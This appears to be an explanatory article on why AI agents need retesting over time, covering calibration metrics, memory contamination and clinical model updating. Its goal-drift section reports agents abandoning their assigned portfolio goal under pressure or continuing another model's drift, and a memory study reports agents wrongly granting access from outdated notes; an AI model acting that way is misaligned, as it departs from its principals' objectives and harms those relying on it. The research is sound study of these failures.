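# Calibration drift, memory contamination and revalidation schedules for long-running AI agents

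## Why a tested agent does not stay tested

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a mail client or a calendar, reads what they return, and picks the next step. Some agents run for weeks or months and keep a memory of earlier work between sessions. Developers test an agent before release, and people continue to trust it because of that test. But over time the agent accumulates memories, its developers replace parts of it, and the work it receives changes. Revalidation means testing the agent again, and a revalidation schedule sets how long anyone may rely on the old result before retesting.

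Suppose an office assistant handles one manager's email for six months. It sorts messages, drafts replies, books meetings, and asks the manager when its confidence is low. In January, before release, its developers gave it 200 test tasks and it completed 184 (92 per cent). Nobody has changed the model's weights (the numbers set during training) since then, but by July the assistant's success rate on such tasks may no longer be 92 per cent.

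### The harness, and one fact on its way through memory

The developers tested more than a language model in January. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. It adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. *MemoHarness* (2026) divides the harness into six parts that a developer can edit separately: context, tools, generation, orchestration, memory and output. Sources differ on whether the harness includes the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) includes it, along with its prompts, tools and memory system. This definition is more useful for questions about testing because people deploy all of these parts together.

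Memory is the part of an agent that changes without anyone deciding to change it. Zhu and colleagues divide memory into four stages, which are writing, storing, retrieving and using. One client request can illustrate all four. In February, a client emails that invoices should go to a new finance address, and never before the fifth of the month.

- Writing: at the end of the session the memory system condenses the day's mail into short notes. The note reads "invoices to new finance address". The condition about the fifth is already gone, because the system had to choose what to keep before it could know what anyone would ask.
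- Storing: the note sits in a file or database beside hundreds of others, including the old address, which nobody deleted.
- Retrieving: in June the manager asks for an invoice to go out. A search step returns the few notes that most resemble the request, and these may include another client's address.
- Using: the model reads the request and the returned notes together, settles on one address, and sends the email.

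A failure at any of these stages can lead to the same misdirected or premature invoice, which is all the manager sees. Zhu and colleagues built the AgingBench benchmark largely to tell such failures apart.

The same pipeline explains how behaviour can change while the weights stay frozen. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent as a retrieval rule that picks a stored case, followed by a fixed model that acts on it. Written out, the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* with memory *M* is

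P(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

where μ is the chance that the retrieval rule picks case *c*, and p is the frozen model's chance of choosing *a* once it has read *s* and *c*. Nothing happens to p between January and July. M is different every week, so the left-hand side is too. Zhu and colleagues supply the other half, the rule by which memory grows:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; θ)

Here H_t is the dialogue of session *t*, U is the procedure that writes the memory, and θ is that procedure's settings, including the summarising model. Each memory is built from the previous one, so a mistake that enters in February can still be there in June. In a system that rewrites its notes, the mistake may also have shaped several later ones.

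Accumulated experience also changes how an agent works. *Experience Rot* (2026) reports that agents with stored records of successful tool use stop checking whether the tool still behaves the same way. After a change to a tool, they copied the old usage 69 per cent of the time when the tool's definition showed the change, and 99 per cent when only the documentation described it. The office assistant has booked hundreds of meetings by July. If the calendar tool then starts requiring an end time instead of a duration, those bookings become bad examples, and a new copy with no history might well do better.

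Developers' own changes can have the same effect. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, which did not affect the API. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from that line, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3 per cent drop.

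### What the January result claims

A score of 92 per cent means that this configuration, with the memory it had on the test date, succeeded in 184 of 200 attempts at these tasks. Without those conditions, the score sounds like a property of the assistant. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) defines a configuration as the model, prompts, orchestration, memory, tools and stopping rules. Memory still deserves separate mention because developers who freeze the rest of the configuration usually let memory keep changing.

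Scores also vary by chance, because agents behave differently from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 75 per cent of the time, which will pass three attempts in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. If the office assistant's 200 tasks count as independent trials, its January score has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a July score of 89 per cent on a similar set would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

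Gao separates three questions that a single pass mark combines: what the agent did, whether the surviving evidence settles that it met its obligations, and whether that conclusion is still fit for use today. The assistant will always have passed in January, but that pass may no longer be fit to cite in July. Gao's system stores each verdict with the identities of the agent, the task and the checking program, and checks whether they still match whenever someone opens the report. If they don't, the old record remains readable but the system withholds it from current use. In a trial on 48 views of stored evidence, many of them deliberately damaged, the system exposed 36 faults that a plain check for altered files missed.

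Comparing identifiers catches changes that somebody recorded, but it is less useful for unrecorded changes. Gao says the checks do not prove that two programs or two providers' services are equivalent, and they will not reveal that the manager's firm has taken on a different kind of client. Someone has to measure the agent again to catch unrecorded changes.

### Calibration drift, memory contamination, post-update regression, and their neighbours

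Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the assistant reports 90 per cent confidence in each of a hundred drafts and about ninety need no correction, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration drift is a change over time in the gap between confidence and accuracy. It matters most where confidence determines what the agent may do alone, as with an assistant that consults the manager only when unsure.

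Memory contamination is harm to an agent's later behaviour from stored content that is false, out of date, or used in a context where it does not belong. The term refers to harm that arises in ordinary use; if an attacker plants the content on purpose, it is called memory poisoning. Not every error by an agent with a memory counts as contamination. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tests agents whose memories hold emails, sets a good criterion in its grading instructions: the grader must not blame memory for a violation that would have occurred without access to it.

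A post-update regression is a task the agent handled before a change to its model, prompt, tools or memory system but fails afterward. To catch these, Anthropic recommends maintaining a set of regression tests from tasks the agent already passes almost every time, so that any drop in the score is a sign that something is broken.

People often file other kinds of change under the same word, "drift". The table sets them side by side.

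| Change | In the office assistant | What it breaks in the January claim |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration drift | Reports 90 per cent confidence in its drafts, while the manager now corrects one in four | Any rule that rests on its confidence, such as "ask when below 80 per cent" |
| Memory contamination | Applies one client's discount to another client's invoice | "With this memory" |
| Post-update regression | Stops attaching agendas after a prompt change | "This configuration" |
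| Concept drift | The firm merges, and half the mail concerns a business that no test task covered | "On these tasks" |
| Goal drift | Was to keep mornings free; fills them after weeks of insistent requests | "On these tasks", if none applied such pressure |
| Decline within one long conversation | Loses a condition from the start of a 300-message thread | "On these tasks", if all of them were short |

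The date in the claim breaks nothing by itself. It allows someone to look up what has happened since.

Concept drift is the oldest of these ideas and comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model can become less accurate because the world has changed since its training data was collected. An agent can likewise do worse even when none of its components have changed. Developers then need new test tasks, and cleaning the agent's memory will not help.

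Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio with one goal, such as profit, then showed them news and emails that favoured the opposite goal, low emissions, but never told them to switch. All the models drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Drift depended heavily on how the goal was worded. In the earlier *Technical Report* (2025) on the same experiments, agents given only a plain statement of the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 on a drift scale from 0 to 1, and a blunter instruction to ignore emissions lowered every model's score.

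The models in that test were from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on models released up to late 2025, and all except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for all 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model continue for ten steps from the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several models that had been steady on their own now carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. This second finding is more worrying for an agent with a long memory, because that memory may well contain a record of past lapses, its own or a predecessor's. It is uncertain how far the result carries over, though, because the transcript was in the model's immediate context, and a memory system would pass on only selected pieces of it.

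Decline within one long conversation normally ends with that conversation, whereas contaminated memory carries over into new sessions. The two can still be hard to tell apart from outside. With the idle-session bug in Claude Code, for example, users saw an agent grow forgetful and repetitive as a session went on, but the cause was an update.

### Evidence decay, and how little work there is on it

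*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on validating agents, uses the term "evidence decay" for cases where a system was once judged acceptable but its operating context has changed enough that the same claim is no longer justified. The evidence for the claim has weakened, even though the agent itself may still work well. The agent may also have become unreliable and still pass every test from its release, because those tests don't cover what changed. The survey identifies three recurring channels for this decay: drift in memory and retrieved context, new versions of tools, and shifts in the environment or workload.

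The age of a test result is a poor guide to whether it still holds. Mirto and colleagues treat freshness as necessary for good evidence but insufficient, since recent data can be invalid too. Yesterday's test is weak evidence if the mail tool changed this morning. They ask for evidence-expiry conditions, which state in advance what kinds of change void a claim, what signals count as sufficient warning, and how much to test again afterwards. For the office assistant, such a condition might state that a new version of the mail tool voids the January result for every task that sends mail, and that a doubling of the manager's corrections in a fortnight is a warning. In either case, it might require rerunning the sending tasks first. An event that voids earlier evidence whatever its age, such as the new version of the mail tool, is an invalidation trigger.

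Few researchers have studied whether an agent's test results stay valid over time. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records, kept 262 papers, and gave each one main subject. Validity over time was the main subject of 14 papers (5.3 per cent), compared with 105 on the quality of agents' behaviour. A second reviewer who labelled the same papers independently counted 10 on validity over time. Seven of the 14 are among the 53 papers from before 2025, and the other seven are among the 209 from 2025 and early 2026, so work on the topic has not kept pace with the field. Only 40 of the 262 papers study a system with persistent memory, the source of much of the trouble described above.

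The compilers acknowledge weaknesses in the count. A single reviewer chose which papers to include, and the numbers measure the quantity of published work, not its quality. The 14 exclude papers on long-run decline that fit better under another heading. The search also stopped at the end of March 2026, too early to include AgingBench or *Experience Rot*. Even allowing for these weaknesses, 14 looks small. Mirto and colleagues list drift slope, calibration drift, memory contamination, revalidation interval and post-update regression as things to measure, but don't say how to compute them. The only measure of time they define is the age of the data behind a decision, and they say the 60-minute limit they attach to it is only an example.

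## Calibration drift: when confidence stops matching results

Calibration drift is probably the easiest quantity on that list to compute. It requires only the confidence the agent reported for each task and whether the task succeeded. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the existing metrics need nothing more, yet researchers outside the calibration subfield often release models and benchmarks without checking whether confidence matches how often the model is right.

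### Measuring the gap

The office assistant's rule is to ask the manager when its confidence is below 80 per cent. In its first quarter, it reports 90 per cent confidence on 500 tasks and 70 per cent on another 500. It gets 450 and 350 right, so its confidence matches its results exactly. Two quarters later, it reports the same confidence on the same number of tasks but gets only 400 and 280 right.

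Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts tasks into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Bin *b* holds n_b of the N tasks, c̄_b is their mean confidence, and ȳ_b is the share that succeeded. For the later quarter this gives 0.5 · |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 · |0.56 − 0.70| = 0.12.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence c_i and its outcome y_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better:

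Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

The calibration intercept α and slope β come from fitting a logistic regression of outcomes on confidence:

ln[P(success) / P(failure)] = α + β · ln[c / (1 − c)]

A perfectly calibrated agent has an intercept of α = 0 and a slope of β = 1. If the slope is near 1, a negative intercept means the agent is overconfident at every confidence level. A slope below 1 means its confidence is too extreme, with too wide a gap between high and low values.

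AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether the agent ranks its successes above its failures. Take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ · pairs tied) / (successes × failures)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Measure | First quarter | Third quarter |
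|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.48 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Errors on tasks done without asking | 50 | 100 |

Unattended errors have doubled, but a developer who watched only AUROC would see a change of 0.02. AUROC depends on the order of the confidence values, not their size, so an agent can become badly overconfident while their order stays the same. The Brier score does change, but overconfidence isn't the main reason. Correcting the two confidence values to 80 and 56 per cent would only lower it from 0.22 to 0.20, because the assistant now fails more often and still can't predict very well which tasks it will fail.

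An agent that reports its average success rate on every task has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for deciding which tasks to hand over. A developer therefore needs at least one measure of calibration, such as ECE, and at least one of how well confidence separates successes from failures, such as AUROC.

ECE is also hard to interpret on small tests because chance alone pushes it above zero. If 200 tasks fall evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated agent will typically show an ECE of about 0.07. A rise from 0.05 to 0.08 on a test of that size could easily be due to chance.

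### What pulls confidence and results apart

The simplest cause of calibration drift is that the agent's tasks get harder. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested tool-using agents on eight benchmarks and asked them to state their confidence. The calibration error was 0.12 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 0.45 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be as hard as possible. Confidence evidently falls more slowly than success as tasks get harder. If a merger of the manager's firm made the assistant's tasks harder, its calibration could therefore worsen along with its success rate.

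A new tool can change a model's confidence as well as its ability. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small model (3 billion parameters), one without tools, one with a tool described in its prompt, and one further trained to use the tool. On questions from one factual set that all three versions got wrong, mean confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.90 with web search and 0.95 after training. On mathematics problems that all three got wrong, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.91 with a code interpreter and 0.89 after training. They attribute the difference to search returning noisy text that looks like support, whereas code either runs or fails. That seems plausible, but most of the rise with search came with the extra training. Accuracy on the factual questions also rose from 15.5 to 43.1 per cent, so the overall gap between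 confidence and results may have narrowed.

Memory can make an agent more confident when it stores information without the doubts attached to it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied memory products that condense conversations into stored facts. In one test, an early remark described a colleague as an administrator, but she later lost those rights in a session the agent never saw. Two commercial products stored the old remark as a plain fact with no sign of its age. An agent using that memory wrongly granted 11 of 16 access requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. The agent granted none when the correction appeared in the same session. In a separate test of wording, five models wrongly granted 81 per cent of requests after reading a flat statement, but between none and 40 per cent when the note said "probably". The effect on calibration is a natural inference,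 since an agent cannot express a doubt missing from its memory, but Kwon tested only a handful of constructed cases and measured actions, not stated confidence.

Replacing an agent's model changes the relation between its confidence and its success abruptly, and sometimes for the better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Their confidence also separated successes from failures better on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A developer who upgrades may therefore get confidence that matches the overall success rate more closely but is no better at identifying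 which tasks failed.

Any of these changes can make an existing threshold unsuitable. "Act alone above 80 per cent" was a sensible rule for the assistant when tasks above that threshold succeeded nine times in ten. By the third quarter, the same rule lets through twice as many errors. An upgrade can cause the reverse problem. If the developer set a high threshold because the old model was overconfident, a better-calibrated successor will keep interrupting the manager unnecessarily.

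### How far off agents are when someone tests them

The most detailed evidence on long tasks comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They gave five open-weight models 646 hard questions that required searching the web, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt and eight attempts per question. The agents had to report their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of attempts went on to succeed, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46. By the end, confidence had dropped to 65 per cent and the ECE to 0.34. Both ECEs equal the difference between mean confidence and the success rate, which can happen only if the agents were overconfident in practically every confidence bin.

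By the end of a task, the agents' stated confidence separated successes from failures well, even though it still overstated their chances by 34 points. Averaged over models and benchmarks, its AUROC rose from about 0.60 at the halfway point to 0.85 at the end. The researchers attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three information-seeking benchmarks, agents explicitly switched to a new line of search at least once in 87 per cent of attempts, with 8.5 switches on average. Confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to whether its replacement will succeed. On command-line coding tasks, where early actions leave lasting effects and agents switch less, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

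How reliably a confidence threshold predicts failure depends on when in a task it is applied. When Li and colleagues flagged every attempt with confidence below 80 per cent, 68 per cent of the flagged attempts failed if they applied the rule halfway, and 95 per cent if they applied it at the end. A developer who tunes a threshold on finished tasks and then uses it to interrupt running ones therefore can't expect the same failure rate among flagged attempts, even if no time has passed since the tuning.

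Miscalibration of this size is fairly easy to reduce. Zhang and colleagues computed 48 statistics from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words at each step, and fitted a simple logistic model to predict success from them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03 and the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.09. AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so most of the gain must have come from lowering confidence overall. Temperature scaling, a cruder method that divides the model's scores by one fitted number, left an error of 0.44 on the same benchmark, probably because it can pull confidence towards the middle of the scale but has no separate term to shift it down.

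Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself to give better confidence estimates. A 7-billion-parameter model attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld, six times per task, and stated at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The training reward was 1 − (c − y)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* the eventual outcome, so honest estimates received the highest reward on average. Four variants of this reward, each with a small added term to keep confidence spread out, cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while task success stayed about the same.

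Much of this apparent gain in self-knowledge comes from the agent learning the base rate, as Hathidara notes. Only 5.7 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts run longer, and mean confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent. An agent that always answered "5.7 per cent" would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents did get better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, mainly because they recognised which tasks were hard.

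A learned base rate is also the part most likely to become outdated. If the tasks change so that an agent trained to expect failure now succeeds at half of them, it will be underconfident until someone retrains or corrects it.

### No one seems to have followed an agent for months

All of these studies measure miscalibration at one time, so they don't show whether calibration drifts over weeks or months of use. No published study appears to track the calibration of a single deployed agent for that long. Rabanser and colleagues call for repeated evaluation over time for this reason. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want calibration metrics to be standard in benchmark reports, which would at least leave a record that later researchers could compare.

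*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a longitudinal test. The researchers used versions of three open models saved at different points in their initial training. For the Olmo 3 models, they trained a confidence estimator on versions from 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the way through and tested it on versions from 40 to 100 per cent. On trivia questions, the old estimator still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.86 for the largest model, against 0.90 for an estimator trained on the later versions. On just the questions that one version answered correctly and another got wrong, the old estimator scored 0.69 and the newer one 0.83.

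In a simpler and more worrying check, the researchers attached an old version's confidence scores, unchanged, to later versions' answers. Over all questions the AUROC was still above 0.8, because the versions mostly got the same questions right and wrong. On the questions where they differed, it was 0.5, no better than chance. A developer who reruns a fixed test after an upgrade could easily see a reassuring average and miss that confidence no longer follows changes in what the model gets right. However, the experiment covers factual recall in models still in training, and an agent in use changes in other ways.

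Two other studies examine how calibration changes within a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) reports that models became more overconfident after a single persuasive message from the user, and that far more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, followed three models over five turns of neutral requests to elaborate. GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 0.36 to 0.63, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed level, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell slightly.

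This result deserves little weight. It rests on 15 questions per model, a third of them open-ended with no single correct answer. As a control, Harshavardhan asked each question five times in separate conversations, and Gemini's error dropped from 0.33 the first time to 0.01 in the later ones. The drop must come from the measurement, not from natural improvement as Harshavardhan concludes, because the model had no record of the earlier conversations. GPT-5.2's rise is no bigger than that drop, so it could come from the measurement too.

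### What medicine has learned from longer records

Doctors have for decades used statistical models to predict patients' risks, and hospitals record the outcomes. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses "calibration drift" to mean the growing disagreement between predicted and observed rates as patients, treatments and policies change. Its main example is EuroSCORE, a 1999 model that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. EuroSCORE soon overestimated that risk because surgery was getting safer, but its successor took about 13 years to arrive. The developers of QRISK, which predicts heart attacks and strokes, update it every year.

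Jenkins and colleagues add that a model can be out of date on its first day. If a risk rises steadily over five years and developers pool all the data, the model fits the middle of the period and is already about two and a half years behind. The same would apply to an agent's threshold tuned on a year of accumulated logs.

The pandemic gave a fast version of the same process. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, built a model of 28-day survival for COVID-19 patients and followed it across 12 hospitals until spring 2022. Survival improved from 77 per cent in the early patients to 89 per cent in the later ones. AUROC barely moved, from 0.772 to 0.758, while the average gap between predicted and observed survival went from 0.047 to 0.119. This is almost exactly the pattern in the office assistant's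 table, in about 35,000 real patients. (Some of the change may reflect place and not time, because the earlier test used only one of the hospitals.)

The researchers then checked the model on a moving window of 2,000 patients and updated it whenever the gap exceeded 0.03. Re-estimating the whole model reduced the overall gap to 0.014. Adjusting only the intercept, a single number that raises or lowers every prediction, reduced it to 0.021.

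Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, found an even stronger case for small corrections. They fitted a model to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using data from patients from 2007 to 2009. They then simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015 and tested each one on the next quarter's patients.

| Quarterly strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
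|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Adjust the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Let a statistical test choose the update | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit the whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

Refitting the model every quarter did about as badly as never updating it, and it badly distorted the calibration slope. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, too few to estimate 15 parameters reliably, so the refitted model mostly fit noise. With updates every two years, and so more data for each one, refitting matched intercept adjustment on the Brier score, but its slope was still worse.

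Intercept adjustment works only when the general level of risk has changed but patients' ranking by risk has not. For example, safer surgery helps nearly everyone, so the patients who were most at risk mostly still are. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, confirmed in simulations that the method did well with small samples and a shifting baseline risk. They also note that it leaves the ranking unchanged and cannot take in a new factor, such as a vaccine. With real COVID-19 records and a rare outcome, no updating method was best throughout.

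### Correcting an agent when outcomes are late or missing

The same correction is easy to apply to an agent. For the office assistant's third quarter, keeping the slope at 1 and fitting only the intercept gives an intercept of −0.69. A stated confidence of 90 per cent becomes 82, and 70 becomes 54, against true success rates of 80 and 56. The calibration error drops from 0.12 to 0.02 without any retraining. The assistant still fails just as often, but the manager can now see that no group of tasks meets a standard of nine in ten.

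*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a result that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new conditions recover most of the lost calibration, because a model's ranking of examples by confidence carries over better than the confidence levels themselves. Fifty outcomes are enough for a rough correction, but at a success rate of 80 per cent their standard error is nearly six percentage points, so they would reveal a fall from 90 to 70 per cent but not one from 90 to 87.

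Where more data exist, a developer can use evidence beyond the agent's stated confidence. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a method that estimates the chance that a remembered claim is wrong, using inputs that include the model's stated confidence, how recent the memory is and where it came from. The method then chooses among three standard ways of recalibrating that estimate on held-out data.

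The comparison with medicine is weaker when it comes to collecting labels. Deaths are hard to miss and hospitals record them, but the office assistant may never learn that a client found its reply confusing, or it may learn in December that an invoice from June went to the wrong address. Late outcomes are a problem in medicine too, though the transplant study partly hides this because its simulated updates used each quarter's one-year outcomes to correct predictions for the next quarter. In real use, the hospital would have had to wait a year for those outcomes, so every correction would have come at least a year late.

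Missing outcomes are worse than late ones, because they are rarely missing at random. The manager reviews only the low-confidence tasks that the assistant refers upwards. Suppose that success on tasks given 90 per cent confidence falls to 60 per cent, while success on those given 70 per cent stays at 70. The assistant will look perfectly calibrated on the tasks the manager sees, while errors accumulate in the work nobody checks. Recalibrating on the reviewed outcomes would change nothing. The manager can detect the fall by checking a random sample of the tasks the assistant did alone, even when nothing seems wrong. Checking one in ten of the 500 would give 50 labels, which is plenty to reveal a fall of 30 points.

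The labels can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks markedly improved the agents' measured calibration, since an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Many agent studies use another language model as the grader. Zhang and colleagues' grader agreed with human experts 90 to 95 per cent of the time, but the disagreements could still account for several points of apparent miscalibration. If the grader changes between two tests, the agent may seem to have drifted when it hasn't.

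More fundamentally, a clinical model is a fixed formula that gives the same patient the same score. Until somebody edits it, its calibration drifts only when the world changes. An agent produces its confidence afresh each time, from a prompt and a memory that may both have changed since the last correction. Adjusting the intercept is therefore most promising for an agent whose parts have stayed the same while its work got gradually harder or easier. A correction made before a model replacement was fitted to a different agent, so the developer should collect new outcomes before relying on any confidence threshold.

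## False memories: how errors enter an agent's memory and spread

The office assistant writes nearly all of its own memory. Any note may be wrong, and the assistant will later use it as background for other work, including writing more notes.

### What counts as contamination

Researchers use "memory contamination" in several senses. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, mean the build-up of hallucinated facts, which are statements that the model invented or garbled while extracting them from a conversation. Their measure is the false share of what the agent has stored:

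ρ = (false facts in memory) / (all facts in memory)

*MemGuard* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover contamination that occurs when the system writes entries, retrieves them, or composes an answer. Under this definition, individually correct entries can contaminate an answer if the system retrieves mismatched ones together. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, focus instead on effects, studying entries that were right for one user but later make the agent's work for another user worse.

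For deciding when to retest an agent, it is better to define contamination by harm to the agent's later behaviour than by the number of false entries. A false note about a client who never writes again raises the false share, ρ, but harms nobody, so a developer has to measure the false share and the harm separately. Yang and colleagues test for harm by running the same task with and without the suspect entry, and count contamination only if the entry made the result worse. Accurate entries used in the wrong context and outdated facts can also do harm, but false entries, unlike these, multiply.

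Memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful content, can do the same damage as contamination. But contamination grows with ordinary work rather than depending on an attack, so a developer can measure its rate. The two also differ in their defences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* that a detector trained to find planted content has nothing to find when the agent wrote the false entry itself.

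### How one wrong note becomes several

In March a client writes that it can't meet on Fridays until its audit is over. The assistant stores "client does not take Friday meetings", leaving out the audit. In May the manager asks for a meeting, the search step returns that note, and the assistant offers only Tuesday and Wednesday. The client picks Wednesday. At the end of the month the assistant summarizes its bookings as "client prefers midweek". This second note is also wrong, and it no longer mentions Fridays or the audit. It looks like independent evidence because it rests on a real booking.

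*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The agent acts on a faulty rule, the record of its actions goes into memory, and the agent then infers a new faulty rule from that record. If the manager deletes the Friday note in June, the midweek note remains. Even if the manager deletes both notes, the assistant could infer the same preference again from the bookings, which are still in memory.

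Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in their agents' logs. They flagged a rule as suspect if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks that retrieved it than on tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules derived from work that used a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But this is weak evidence of cause, as they acknowledge. Hard tasks could produce rules that look bad in every generation even if no rule passed on its error, and the logs don't include the number of rules in each group.

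There is better evidence that agents copy what they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. They tested one agent that wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network of connected devices. All three used the small model GPT-4o-mini. Each began with 100 to 180 records in memory and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks under different rules for what to store.

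| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that later led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

The percentages are success rates. Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, despite having more than 2,000 records to draw on. To test whether errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the driving agent's own paths in the retrieved examples with the correct ones, and it immediately did better. For the memories that stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between results with corrected and uncorrected examples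 also widened during the run, as one would expect if errors were causing further errors.

### How far the false share can climb

A small model shows why copying matters so much. It is an illustration and not a fit to any real agent.

Suppose the assistant gets b = 2 per cent of its notes wrong even when everything it works from is correct. A share q of new notes builds on one older entry, picked at random, and a note that builds on a false entry is always false. If f is the false share of memory at the moment, the chance that the next note is false is

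g(f) = q·f + (1 − q·f)·b

The false share stops changing when new notes are false exactly as often as old ones, so that g(f) = f. Solving for f gives

f* = b / (1 − q·(1 − b))

If half of new notes build on an older entry, f* is 0.02 / 0.51, or about 4 per cent. If nine in ten do, it is 0.02 / 0.118, or about 17 per cent, even though the assistant's base error rate is the same. Halving that rate in the second case would reduce the false share only to 9 per cent, so the assistant's reliance on its own notes can affect the false share more than its accuracy in writing them.

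The false share also climbs slowly, so a test soon after release would find almost no errors. In a memory that only grows, each new note is a smaller part of the total than the last. If the memory starts with 100 correct notes and nine in ten new notes build on old ones, the false share would be about 4 per cent at 1,000 notes and 7 per cent at 10,000.

An important difference from this model is that real agents usually read several entries at once and are more likely to repeat a falsehood when more of those entries agree on it. To study the consequences, Chen and colleagues gave an agent ten records of a figure for an invented company, nine of which had the same digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the system retrieved eight records at random, the agent answered a plain question about the figure, and the answer was added to its memory.

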